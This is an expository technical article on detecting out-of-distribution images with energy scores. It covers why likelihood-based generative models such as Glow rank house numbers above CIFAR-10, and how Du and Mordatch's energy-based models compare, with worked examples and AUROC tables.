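# Energy-based models and classifier energy scores for detecting out-of-distribution inputs

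## Out-of-distribution inputs, energy functions and why likelihood failed

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that comes from a different source than the data a model was trained on. A neural network trained to sort photographs into animals and vehicles can only output one of its classes, so it will assign one to a photograph of a house number, often with high confidence. OOD detection is the task of identifying such inputs before anyone relies on the network's answer.

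A detector assigns each input x a single number, its score, and compares that score with a threshold. The operator sets the threshold on in-distribution data, usually so that a fixed share of it, such as 95%, passes. The detector accepts inputs on one side of the threshold and flags those on the other, which may then be refused, checked by a human or sent to a fallback system. The task differs from ordinary two-class classification because the outliers are open-ended. A developer may have few or no examples of them, and the next outlier may not resemble any of those examples.

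One family of scores uses an energy function E(x), which should be low for inputs like the training data and high for everything else, so a higher energy marks an input as more likely to be an outlier. The two common sources of energy functions are trained energy models and ordinary classifiers. A trained energy model is a network whose energy function defines an unnormalised density fitted to the data. The classifier energy score comes from a classifier that was not trained as a density model. It is E(x) = -log Σₖ exp(fₖ(x)), where fₖ(x) is the logit for class k, the raw score that the network outputs before the scores are converted to probabilities.

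### Energy, density and the constant Z

Any energy function defines a probability density, provided that the integral below is finite:

p(x) = exp(-E(x)) / Z, with Z = ∫ exp(-E(x)) dx.

Z, the partition function, makes the density integrate to one. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 coordinates, and nobody can compute the integral exactly over that many dimensions when E is a neural network. For ranking inputs this does not matter, because Z is the same for all of them and cancels:

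log p(x₁) - log p(x₂) = E(x₂) - E(x₁).

Of two inputs, the one with lower energy always has the higher density. Any model that outputs a density p(x) also defines an energy, E(x) = -log p(x), so when a density model ranks outliers wrongly, this energy ranks them wrongly too.

### Measuring a detector

AUROC is the chance that a random in-distribution input ranks as more normal than a random outlier. Suppose four in-distribution inputs have energies 1, 2, 3 and 6, and three outliers have energies 4, 5 and 8, with lower energy meaning more normal. The outliers at 4 and 5 each have higher energy than three of the in-distribution inputs, and the outlier at 8 has higher energy than all four. Ten of the 4 × 3 = 12 pairs are therefore in the right order, so the AUROC is 10/12, or about 0.83. A tied pair would count as half.

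FPR95 is the share of outliers that the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, so lower is better. With only four in-distribution inputs, accepting 95% means accepting all four, which puts the threshold at 6. The detector then also accepts two of the three outliers, those at 4 and 5, so the FPR95 is 2/3, or 0.67. The single in-distribution input at 6 lowers the AUROC only slightly but raises the FPR95 a lot. On real data, too, a detector can have a good AUROC and a poor FPR95.

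A score with an AUROC of 0.5 does no better than guessing, while one with an AUROC near 0 separates the two sources almost perfectly but ranks them in the wrong order.

A handful of image sets recur throughout this literature:

- CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as frogs, horses, ships and trucks, and is the usual in-distribution set.
- CIFAR-100 has the same format and 100 classes, many of them animals and vehicles too, which makes it the standard near-OOD test (outliers that resemble the training data).
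- SVHN (Street View House Numbers) consists of cropped photographs of digits on buildings, and serves as a far-OOD test (outliers that look plainly different).
- Textures is a collection of photographs of patterned surfaces, such as woven, cracked or dotted ones.
- CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces.
- Constant images have a single colour throughout.
- Noise images have every pixel value drawn at random, independently of the others.

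### House numbers more likely than the training data

In 1994, Christopher Bishop proposed using low density to detect outliers among a neural network's inputs. This long seemed infeasible for images because nobody could learn a good enough density. By 2018, several kinds of generative model could learn one, and Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tested the idea in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018).

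Their main model was Glow, a normalizing flow. A flow is an invertible network f that maps an image x to a latent vector z = f(x) with a simple density, usually a standard Gaussian. The density of the image follows exactly from the change-of-variables formula:

log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|.

The second term, the volume term, accounts for how much f stretches or squeezes space around x. The researchers trained a version of Glow small enough for one GPU on CIFAR-10 by maximum likelihood, then computed the density of images from other sources. They reported it in bits per dimension, which is -log₂ p(x) divided by the number of coordinates. This is an energy in the sense above, averaged over coordinates, so outliers should get higher values.

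| Images given to a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 | Average bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, training images | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10, test images | 3.464 |
| SVHN, test images | 2.389 |
| Constant (mid-grey) | 0.589 |
| Random noise | 15.773 |

Of the out-of-distribution inputs, only the noise received a lower density than the CIFAR-10 test images. The house numbers from SVHN averaged over one bit per dimension less than the CIFAR-10 test images, and fewer bits mean higher density. Over 3,072 dimensions the gap is about 3,300 bits, so the model's density for a typical house number is roughly 2 to the power 3,300 times its density for a typical CIFAR-10 image. Histograms showed that the whole SVHN distribution had shifted, so the difference in averages was not due to a few odd images.

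The same thing happened with a Glow trained on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, which scored 2.958 bits on its own test images and 1.833 on the handwritten digits of MNIST. A Glow trained on CelebA gave higher likelihood to SVHN than to its own data. One trained on ImageNet, a large and varied photograph collection, gave much higher likelihood to SVHN and modestly higher likelihood to both CIFAR sets. Two models that are not flows also reversed the order on both CIFAR-10 against SVHN and FashionMNIST against MNIST: PixelCNN, an autoregressive model that predicts each pixel from the ones before it, and a variational autoencoder, which models images through a compressed latent code and approximates their likelihood.

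The failure depends on which dataset the model is trained on. A Glow model trained on SVHN correctly gave CIFAR-10 the lower likelihood. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, measured both directions with a newer flow, ResFlow. Its likelihood had an AUROC of 0.026 when it was trained on CIFAR-10 with SVHN as the outliers, and 0.997 when the datasets were swapped.

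Nalisnick and colleagues found that SVHN images still had higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images when they trained a flow whose volume term is the same for every input. They had initially suspected the volume term because it was much larger for SVHN images, while their latent density was slightly lower. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glows changed almost nothing. Stopping the training early would not have helped either, since the likelihood curves for the two datasets never crossed.

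What they offered instead was an argument from variance. Expand log p to second order around the mean image, and assume that the two datasets share that mean, which is roughly true of SVHN and CIFAR-10. The difference in average log-likelihood between outliers q and training data p* is then about

½ Tr[ ∇² log p(x₀) (Σ_q - Σ_p*) ],

where the Σ are the covariances of the pixels. For the constant-volume flow the curvature is negative whatever the network's weights, and SVHN has the smaller variance in all three colour channels. Negative times negative is positive, so SVHN must score higher. In the researchers' phrase, SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. The account also predicts that draining an image of contrast will raise its likelihood, and it did, for both datasets. It is a local approximation, though, and the clean version covers only one restricted type of flow.

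### High density, hardly any probability

The Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates anything that looks like a house number, even though it gives house numbers higher density than CIFAR-10 images. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, argued that these facts are consistent because high density does not imply high probability. Probability is density times volume, so in high dimensions a region with lower density can still hold more probability if its volume is large enough.

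In a high-dimensional Gaussian, the point of highest density is far from almost every sample. For example, a Gaussian in d = 3,072 dimensions might have variance one in each coordinate and mean zero, with zero representing an all-grey image. Up to a constant, the energy is E(x) = ‖x‖²/2, which is lowest, at 0, for the all-grey image. A sample has a squared length close to d, so its energy is close to d/2 = 1,536, with a standard deviation of about 39. Almost every sample therefore lies in a thin shell at distance √d ≈ 55 from the centre. The all-grey image has the highest density, but its energy is about 39 standard deviations below the mean energy of samples.

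If the outliers come from a second Gaussian with the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.9 instead of 1, their energy averages 0.81 × 1,536 ≈ 1,244. This is 292 below the in-distribution average, and the two energy distributions overlap very little, so the AUROC is practically 0 even though the density model is exactly right. With a standard deviation of 1.1, the outliers' energy averages 1,859 and the AUROC is practically 1. This example reproduces the one-way failure between CIFAR-10 and SVHN without a neural network.

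The shell is an example of a typical set, the region where -log p(x) is close to its average, which is the entropy of the distribution. Nalisnick and colleagues used this idea to build a test that averages -log p(x) over a batch of M inputs and flags the batch if the result is too far from the training average in either direction. They set the tolerance using resampled batches of held-out data. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of SVHN batches at M = 2 and all of them at M = 10, while flagging about 1% of CIFAR-10 batches.

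The two-sided test can miss out-of-distribution inputs because it reduces an image to one number, and many unrelated images share that number. Under the Gaussian, for example, an image in which every coordinate equals 1, a uniform and slightly brighter grey, has a squared length of exactly d and an energy of exactly 1,536. It is as typical as an input can be by this measure, but the distribution would never produce it. The test flagged only about a fifth of the 150-image batches from CIFAR-100. For a Glow trained on CelebA, the likelihoods of CIFAR-10 images peaked at almost the same value as those of the faces, so the test could not tell them apart.

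*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) uses the same distinction to explain why models assign high density to outliers simpler than the training data but not to more complex ones. Simple images vary along fewer directions than complex ones, so a model can place a very high density on the thin region they occupy while giving it almost no volume, and therefore almost no probability. High density over the larger region occupied by more complex outliers would add up to substantial probability, and the model would generate such images, which does not happen.

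### Simple images get low energy

In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) compared twelve datasets, whereas earlier work had mostly compared pairs. A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 assigned the highest likelihood to constant images, followed by drawings and digits on empty backgrounds, clothing, house numbers, natural photographs and finally noise. Simpler images seemed to receive higher likelihoods.

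To measure simplicity, they compressed each image with a lossless format such as PNG and recorded the file size in bits per dimension, L(x). For models trained on CIFAR-10, L(x) had a correlation with the log-likelihood of -0.94 for Glow and -0.96 for PixelCNN++, a later version of PixelCNN. The correlation was weaker, around -0.77, for models trained on FashionMNIST. They also averaged noise images over blocks of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels and scaled them back up. The likelihood rose as the blocks grew.

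Averaging noise also reduces its contrast, so the block experiment alone cannot separate the effect of complexity from that of variance. The constant and noise images that Serrà and colleagues built can, because each single pixel value has the same uniform distribution in both sets, and therefore the same variance. The sets differ only in that all pixels in a constant image have the same value, while those in a noise image are independent. Yet the two sets are at opposite ends of the likelihood scale, so variance per pixel is not enough to explain the order, and the dependence between neighbouring pixels must also play a part.

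Their remedy was to subtract the file size from the energy, which gives the score S(x) = -log₂ p(x) - L(x). If we treat the compressor as a second, general-purpose density model with -log₂ p₀(x) = L(x), S is a likelihood ratio. An input counts as in-distribution only if the trained model predicts it better than a generic image compressor. The table gives AUROCs for Glow trained on CIFAR-10.

| Outliers | Likelihood | File size alone | Distance from average likelihood | S (likelihood and file size) |
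|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.024 | 0.000 | 0.963 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.077 | 0.845 | 0.950 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.483 | 0.576 | 0.736 |
| CelebA | 0.621 | 0.414 | 0.458 | 0.863 |
| Noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

On SVHN, a model that took hours to train performs about as poorly as using image file size as the score. The typicality test for single inputs, shown in the third column, corrects this failure on SVHN but does worse than chance on faces. S is the best of the four scores throughout, but it is sensitive to the choice of compressor. Its AUROC on SVHN was 0.787 with PNG, 0.950 with the newer FLIF format and 0.974 with JPEG2000.

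Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, showed where the preference for simple data comes from. For inputs from any source Q and a model P_θ, the average log-likelihood splits exactly in two. Written for energies, the split is

average energy over Q = KL(Q‖P_θ) + H(Q) - log Z.

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly the model fits Q and is the useful term for detection. The second, the entropy of Q, measures how spread out Q is and doesn't depend on the model. In the Gaussian example with the narrower outliers, the divergence raises their energy by 32, while the entropy term lowers it by 324, about ten times as much. A likelihood ratio cancels the entropy term on average, which helps explain why S works.

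Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem themselves raise a serious objection to this account. House numbers don't belong in CIFAR-10, and if the two sources do not overlap at all, a perfect model would have infinite divergence and give SVHN infinite energy. Real models give SVHN low energy, so they must also fit the data badly in the regions that matter here. Entropy decides the ranking only because the divergence term is much smaller than it should be.

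Kim and Yoon tested the entropy explanation by adding Gaussian noise to the SVHN images only, which raises their entropy but leaves the digits in place. The AUROC of a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 rose from near 0 to near 1 once the noise had a standard deviation above about 0.01. In practice, a detector has no labels showing which inputs are out of distribution, so they used a second network to set the amount of noise. It compares the features of each input with those of the training images and adds more noise the less similar the features are. The flow then scores the noisy image. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, this raised the AUROC from 0.026 to 0.992.

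For comparison, a control that fed the flow only the noise, without the image, gave 0.994, and one that used the similarity itself as the score, without a flow, gave 0.995. The experiment is good evidence that entropy drives the likelihood of a flow, but the detector's performance on this pair comes almost entirely from the pretrained features. The flow did help when the similarity was replaced with an artificially weak one. With SVHN as the training set and CIFAR-10 as the outliers, it raised the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.82, though likelihood already works in that direction.

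The pattern extends beyond photographs. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) describes a density model of brain recordings sampled at 100 Hz. Resampling the signals at 125, 150 and 200 Hz made them look increasingly smooth. The model consistently gave the altered signals higher likelihoods than the originals, and gave the most strongly altered ones the highest. The pattern was consistently rare, however, across the 47 tabular datasets in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026), which the paper attributes to fewer dimensions and weaker correlation between features.

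### What a flow learns about images

If poor fit is part of the problem, we need to know what these models learn instead of image content. In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) examined the inner workings of flows to find out.

Most flows for images consist of coupling layers. Each layer hides part of the image and uses the visible part to compute a shift t and a scale s for the hidden part, which becomes (hidden + t) × exp(s). The volume term is the sum of the s values, so training pushes s up. But a large s also enlarges the latent vector and lowers its Gaussian density, unless hidden + t is close to zero. The likelihood is therefore high when -t closely predicts the hidden pixels. In the usual checkerboard pattern, every hidden pixel has visible neighbours, and neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours in almost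 any picture.

A flow trained on images of clothing predicted the hidden pixels of handwritten digits as well as those of clothing. Smooth regions are the easiest to predict, which explains why simple images receive high likelihood. Even with half of each image hidden, so that the flow could not rely on neighbouring pixels, it reconstructed the missing halves of digits it had never seen. Its earlier layers had encoded information about one half in the other, and later layers decoded it.

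Flows can easily tell the datasets apart when researchers train them to raise the likelihood of one and lower that of another. Ordinary maximum likelihood training does not require this separation. Kirichenko and colleagues proved that for any bounded density and any finite set of outliers, there is another density that agrees with the first on every training image and is arbitrarily high on the outliers. The proof puts tiny balls around the training images, which together hold little probability, and moves the remaining probability to the outliers. Both densities have the same training loss, so which one a training run ends up near depends on the architecture and the optimiser.

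Adding a narrow bottleneck to the networks inside the coupling layers, so that they could not simply copy neighbouring pixels, moved FashionMNIST above MNIST in the ranking and narrowed the gap between CelebA and SVHN without closing it. Training flows on the 1,792 features that an ImageNet classifier computes from each image, instead of the 3,072 pixel values, helped more. Flows trained on CelebA or SVHN features reached AUROCs close to 1 against the other datasets, and a flow trained on CIFAR-10 features reached 0.73 against SVHN. Using features reduced the number of dimensions by less than half, so dimension alone cannot account for the difference.

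Better density modelling does not reliably improve detection either. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) includes an experiment in which a Gaussian model's covariance was gradually replaced with the identity matrix. At every step, the fit to the in-distribution data got worse and outlier detection improved. The same paper reports catastrophic detection failures for a Diffusion Transformer, a much more recent kind of image generator than Glow.

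### A perfect density is not enough

Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argued that even a flawless model, suitably corrected, would not reliably detect outliers, because density depends on the coordinates used to represent the data, and whether a point is an outlier should not. The explanations so far do not rule out such a model.

Which inputs a density detector flags can depend on the scale used to record them. Suppose a quantity x lies between 0 and 1 with probability 0.9 and between 1 and 2 with probability 0.1, spread evenly within each interval. The densities are 0.9 and 0.1, so the detector would flag values above 1 first. Now record x on a scale that stretches the first interval to 90 times its length and leaves the second unchanged. The density in the first interval falls to 0.9/90 = 0.01, while the density in the second stays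 at 0.1, so the detector would flag the more common values first. The densities are correct on both scales, and the change of scale loses no information.

For an invertible change of coordinates z = f(x), the general rule in terms of energy is

E_new(f(x)) = E_old(x) + log |det ∂f/∂x|,

up to a constant. The added term can be almost anything. Le Lan and Dinh proved that for practically any ranking of the inputs there is a continuous, invertible change of coordinates under which the true density produces that ranking, and that altering a single coordinate of the input is enough. Typicality tests do not escape. One can always choose coordinates in which the data are uniform, so that every point has the same density and is equally typical. Even fixing the final distribution in advance, say as a standard Gaussian, does not help: another change of coordinates leaves the whole distribution as it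 was and swaps the densities of one chosen inlier and one chosen outlier.

Le Lan and Dinh argue that the choice of coordinates matters even when nobody stretches the axes to fool a detector. Pixel values seem like the natural coordinates for an image, but they are the product of sensor tuning, image processing and downsampling, none of which anyone chose with outliers in mind. Le Lan and Dinh also build an example in plain pixel space. Nearly all the pixels are shades of black spread over a range of values, and about one in a thousand is pure white. The white pixels stand out to the eye, but they all fall within a very small range of values, so their density equals that of the black ones. A density detector with a perfect model picks out one particular dark grey instead.

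Under the theorem, density can still work in a given set of coordinates, but its success depends partly on the choice of coordinates. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) shows that likelihood is the optimal detector if the outliers are uniformly distributed. A distribution that is uniform in one set of coordinates need not be uniform in another, so choosing coordinates is implicitly a guess about where outliers fall. The ratio of two densities doesn't depend on the coordinates, because the stretching factor from a change of coordinates appears in both densities and cancels. However, using a ratio requires specifying the second density, which is an explicit guess about the outliers, as S does with an image compressor.

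These problems affect any score interpreted as -log p(x), including the energy from a trained energy model. Leaving out Z changes no ranking, so it avoids none of them. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem's entropy argument explicitly covers energy-based models. The classifier energy score is not fitted to the density of the inputs, so these results do not rule it out, but it cannot be justified as a density estimate either. For trained energy models, the theory does not determine how any particular pair of datasets will rank, since that depends on the architecture, the training procedure and the coordinates. Du and Mordatch's 2019 energy model, trained on the same CIFAR-10 pixels as Glow, gave SVHN the higher energy more often than not.

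## Du and Mordatch's energy model trained on CIFAR-10

Researchers used energy models to detect outliers before anyone noticed the failure of flows. In *Deep Structured Energy Based Models for Anomaly Detection*, Zhai, Cheng and colleagues (2016) trained neural networks on nine datasets of tables, sequences and images. Each network had a single output, the energy. They trained the networks with score matching, which needs no sampling. It adds Gaussian noise to a training example, takes one step down the energy gradient, f(x) = x - ∇E(x), and adjusts the network so that the step lands close to the clean original.

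This gave them two outlier scores, the energy itself and the reconstruction error. The reconstruction error is the squared distance between an input and its reconstruction f(x), which equals ‖∇E(x)‖², the squared length of the energy gradient. Normal inputs should lie near a local minimum of the energy, where the gradient is small. The gradient is also small near a local maximum, so reconstruction error can miss an outlier there that energy would catch, although local maxima become very rare in high dimensions.

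For CIFAR-10, Zhai and colleagues treated one class as normal and mixed in images from the other classes as outliers, at a proportion of 30%. Energy had a mean F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.878, compared with 0.868 for reconstruction error and 0.852 for the best competing method. Energy scored higher than reconstruction error on eight of the nine datasets and slightly lower on the ninth, a medical table with ten columns.

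These tests were easier in one respect than CIFAR-10 against SVHN, because the outliers came from the same collection as the normal images. A tendency to assign low energy to simple images would therefore have harmed detection less. The energy function also contained a term ½‖x - b‖², which raises the energy of any input far from a learned point b, regardless of the rest of the network.

Combining energy with reconstruction error can also improve detection. In *Revisiting Energy-based Tabular Anomaly Detection*, Niimi (2026) compared the energy of a deep Boltzmann machine, an older type of energy model with layers of hidden units, with the reconstruction error of a separate network. Energy had an AUROC of 0.713 on a table of bank customers and 0.995 on network traffic, while reconstruction error had 0.731 and 0.993. Averaging the two rankings gave 0.745 and 0.9953, a small but statistically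 significant gain on both datasets.

### The likelihood gradient

Du and Mordatch (2019), in *Implicit Generation and Modeling with Energy-Based Models*, trained their energy model by maximum likelihood, the objective that Glow also uses. Writing ⟨ ⟩ for an average and θ for the network's weights, the quantity to minimise is

L(θ) = ⟨E_θ(x)⟩_data + log Z(θ).

Training does not need Z itself, only the gradient of log Z with respect to the weights:

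∇ log Z = (1/Z) ∇ ∫ exp(-E_θ(x)) dx = -∫ [exp(-E_θ(x)) / Z] ∇E_θ(x) dx.

The expression in square brackets is the model's own density, so the integral is an average over samples from the model. The full gradient is therefore

∇L = ⟨∇E_θ(x)⟩_data - ⟨∇E_θ(x)⟩_model.

Training moves the weights against this gradient, which lowers the energy of the data and raises the energy of samples from the model, called negative samples. When the model matches the data, the two averages are equal and the weights stop moving.

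A case with only three possible inputs, A, B and C, shows the effect. Suppose the data consist of A and B in equal parts, and the model starts with energies of 1, 1 and 0. It gives C a probability of 0.58 and A and B 0.21 each. If each energy is a free parameter, its gradient is the input's share of the data minus the input's share of the model's samples: 0.29 for A and B, and -0.58 for C. One step of size 1 lowers A and B to 0.71 and raises C to 0.58. But if the sampler never produces C, and returns A and B equally often, the estimated gradient is zero everywhere, so training appears to have finished even though C still has the lowest energy.

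### The training algorithm

Du and Mordatch used a convolutional network with about 5 million weights. Each training step on CIFAR-10 has five parts:

1. Draw 128 training images, with pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
2. Choose 128 starting images for the negative samples. Each comes from a replay buffer of 10,000 earlier samples with a probability of 95%, and is otherwise uniform random noise.
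3. Move each starting image through 60 steps of Langevin sampling, x ← x - s∇ₓE(x) + ω, where s = 10 and ω is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.005.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the average of E(x⁺) - E(x⁻) + E(x⁺)² + E(x⁻)², where x⁺ is a training image and x⁻ a negative sample.
5. Add the new negative samples to the buffer.

Sixty steps are too few to turn noise into a good sample, so the buffer stores images that can go through the sampler repeatedly. With a 5% chance of a fresh start, a negative sample has had about 20 rounds on average, or 1,200 steps, once the buffer has filled. The fresh starts add about six new images per batch.

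The squared terms in part 4 penalise large energies. The likelihood gradient depends only on differences in energy, so adding the same constant to every energy leaves it unchanged. Du and Mordatch found that without a penalty the energies drifted until the arithmetic became unstable. They also applied spectral normalisation, which divides each layer's weights by their largest singular value. This limits how sharply the energy can change between neighbouring images as the sampler moves. They also clipped each component of the gradient in part 3 at 0.01, so a single step moves a pixel by at most 0.1, apart from the noise.

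The sampler only loosely samples from exp(-E)/Z. In theory, a step size of 10 requires noise with a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5, roughly 900 times what Du and Mordatch used. Ignoring clipping, noise this weak corresponds to sampling from a density in which every energy is multiplied by 800,000.

*Compositional Visual Generation and Inference with Energy Based Models* (2020) reports that the CIFAR-10 model gives all its training images energies between -0.01 and 0.01, and attributes this narrow range to the penalty and spectral normalisation. If these energies were taken literally, exp(-E) would vary by only about 2% across those images. The small scale doesn't affect AUROC, which depends only on how the energies rank, but the raw values are not log-densities in any useful sense.

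### What negative samples can correct

If the network gives low energy to a kind of image that never occurs in the data, Langevin steps will tend to move nearby samples toward those images, and the next update will raise their energy. Training a flow doesn't include a search for such errors. A flow's density always integrates to one, so raising it on the training images must lower it somewhere, but nothing directs the reduction at a particular region where the density is wrongly high.

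The correction affects only the images the sampler reaches and others that the network treats similarly. A valley that no sample enters can stay as low as C in the example above.

Even a perfect sampler would rarely visit regions that have high density but hold little probability because their volume is small, so training with one would not correct wrongly low energies there. Glow, similarly, assigns high density to house numbers but never generates them. With weak noise, a sampler behaves more like plain gradient descent and moves toward low energy regardless of volume. Du and Mordatch's imperfect sampler may therefore find some of the wrongly low-energy regions that a perfect one would miss. This is a conjecture, since their experiments do not test how the noise level affects outlier detection.

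### The results

Du and Mordatch compared the energies of CIFAR-10 test images with those of five kinds of outlier, including interpolations, which blend separate CIFAR-10 images. The table gives AUROCs, which are based on likelihoods for PixelCNN++ and Glow.

| Outliers | Energy model | PixelCNN++ | Glow |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Textures | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Constant images | 0.30 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
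| Uniform noise | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10 interpolations | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Average | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

The energy model has the highest average AUROC of the three models, and the only one above 0.5. On SVHN it corrects the direction of the ranking, but an AUROC of 0.63 means a house number still has lower energy than a CIFAR-10 image in 37% of pairs. On Textures it does slightly worse than guessing. On constant images it ranks in the wrong direction, giving the constant image lower energy in 70% of pairs.

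The average also overstates the energy model's performance, because it includes noise, which every method separates perfectly. Without the noise row, the averages are 0.53 for the energy model, 0.34 for PixelCNN++ and 0.28 for Glow. The energy model still outperforms the others by about as much, but its average is roughly at chance.

The comparison covers one trained model of each kind, and results for the baselines vary. Serrà and colleagues measured 0.083 for their Glow model on SVHN, compared with 0.24 here. A gap of 0.3 or more on SVHN is probably too large to come from chance differences in training, but the gap of 0.01 between the energy model and PixelCNN++ on interpolations is not meaningful.

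### Two explanations for the improvement

Du and Mordatch suggested that their model did better because negative sampling helps remove false minima and because the energy network has a flexible structure that can use the whole image at once.

Constant images have lower energy than most photographs, so negative sampling did not remove all the false minima. The sampler starts from noise in every batch, so noise should have high energy. But Glow and PixelCNN++ also separate noise perfectly without any negative samples, so the noise result does not help decide whether the explanation is right. Du and Mordatch observed that outlier detection improved as training progressed, which fits the explanation, but longer training also changes a network in many other ways.

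Running the sampler for longer gives more direct evidence of false minima. Du and Mordatch noticed that their images became increasingly saturated after many steps, and wrote that the high-likelihood images of such models are often heavily saturated and dominated by texture. In *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models*, Nijkamp, Hill and colleagues (2019) found the same problem in every earlier model of this type they examined, including Du and Mordatch's ImageNet model. Long runs ended in unrealistic images with much lower energy than the data. False minima therefore remain after training, and if some of them resemble textures, the poor result on Textures is to be expected.

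Nijkamp and colleagues also explained why training can look successful when the sampler has not converged. If sampling always starts from noise and adds little noise at each step, training adjusts the slope of the energy so that samples get from noise to realistic images in the available number of steps. Training with twice as many steps halves the distance covered in each. The sampler stops at plausible images because it runs out of steps, and more steps may lead to lower energies.

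If sampling continues from stored images with too little noise, the energy tends to flatten out. Nijkamp and colleagues credit Du and Mordatch's occasional restarts from noise with preventing this, a role the 2019 paper did not recognise. Du and Mordatch cited the similar energies of their samples and training images as evidence that the sampler matched the model. But those energies can become similar after only a few updates, even when the sampler is far from converging.

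Nijkamp and colleagues used stronger, carefully tuned noise and 500 sampling steps per update to train models whose images stayed realistic over long sampling runs. Their experiments concerned image generation, so they don't show whether such models also detect outliers better.

Du and Mordatch argued that a flow must leave false density on the bridges between groups of images, because it transforms one connected cloud of points continuously and cannot cut it into separate pieces. If this structural explanation is right, a flow should do poorly on blends of two images, which may fall on those bridges. Glow does have the lowest AUROC on these interpolations, 0.59 against 0.70 for the energy model. But PixelCNN++ reaches 0.71, even though predicting pixels one after another should make it hard to score an image as a whole.

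The structural account explains little about constant images. A network that can use the whole image could easily assign high energy to a blank one, but maximum likelihood training does not require it to, and the same is true of Kirichenko and colleagues' flows. The energy model differs from the other models in architecture, size, training procedure and regularisation, so the table cannot show how much each contributed.

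### Improved contrastive divergence

Part 4 of the algorithm treats the negative samples as fixed images. In reality they depend on the weights, because changing the energy changes where the sampler goes. Du, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Contrastive Divergence Training of Energy-Based Model*, set out to restore the missing term. They started from the contrastive divergence objective,

KL(p_data‖p_θ) - KL(q_θ‖p_θ),

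where p_θ is the model's density and q_θ is the distribution of images that the sampler produces in its limited number of steps. The usual gradient leaves out the effect of the weights on q_θ. To account for it, they added the loss

L_KL = ⟨E(x)⟩_q + ⟨log q_θ(x)⟩_q,

holding the weights of E fixed and changing only the way the sampler moves. The first part is small when the sampler reaches low energies, and the second is small when its samples are diverse. Without this loss, they argue, the network can learn an energy that simply makes sampling difficult.

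To compute the first part, they differentiate through only the last Langevin step. Differentiating through every step took over three times as long on MNIST and did not improve the images. For the second part, they measure the distance from each sample to its nearest neighbour among 100 earlier samples. This is a crude estimate of diversity, but good enough to discourage the samples from all becoming the same image.

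The derivation has a sign problem. Differentiating the objective directly gives the missing term a minus sign, which would push the sampler away from the model's distribution, while L_KL pulls it closer. The loss is therefore better understood as a way to keep the sampler close to that distribution than as the exact missing part of the gradient. It is still useful, because training with it stayed stable without spectral normalisation or gradient clipping and took about 20% more computation.

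Du and colleagues also began altering stored images with colour shifts, flips, rescaling and blur before sampling from them again. They summed the energies from three networks, which took the image as input at full, half and quarter resolution, and added self-attention, which lets distant parts of an image interact. The table compares the AUROCs they report for the 2019 model and the new one, both trained on CIFAR-10 without class labels.

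| Outliers | Du and Mordatch | Du and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| Textures | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-10 interpolations | 0.70 | 0.65 |

The gains on the first three are large. The 2019 model had done no better than guessing on CIFAR-100, which Grathwohl and colleagues had added to its tests. The score on interpolations fell slightly. The comparison omits constant images, the 2019 model's worst failure, so it does not show whether the new training fixed that problem.

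Du and colleagues attribute the gains to a sampler that explores more widely and so leaves fewer false minima. They ran 1,000 steps of plain gradient descent on the energies of the old and new CIFAR-10 models. The old model's images ended up with strange hues, while the new model's still looked natural. This comparison is the best support so far for the negative-sampling explanation, because the model with fewer visible false minima also detects most outliers better.

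It does not establish that the added loss was responsible. The researchers removed their changes in stages but measured only image quality, using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better ones. FID fell from 169.7 with none of the main changes to 133.8 with altered starting images, 53.8 with several resolutions as well, and 25.1 with the full loss. They gave no corresponding AUROCs, so it is unclear which change helped with outliers. The altered starting images could plausibly have helped, because blurring and enlarging produce smooth, simple images, to which density models tend to assign too high a density, and starting sampling from them lets training raise the energy nearby.

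### Better images without better detection

Later energy models suggest that good image generation does not ensure good detection. Wang, Xue and Dixon (2026), in *Energy Generative Modeling*, tested a 2025 model with an FID of 3.34 on CIFAR-10, compared with 40.6 for Du and Mordatch's single model. The newer model's energy had an AUROC of only 0.303 on SVHN, about as bad as PixelCNN++, and 0.533 on Textures. The network normally takes a time value as a second input, which the researchers fixed at 0.5, and other values might give different results.

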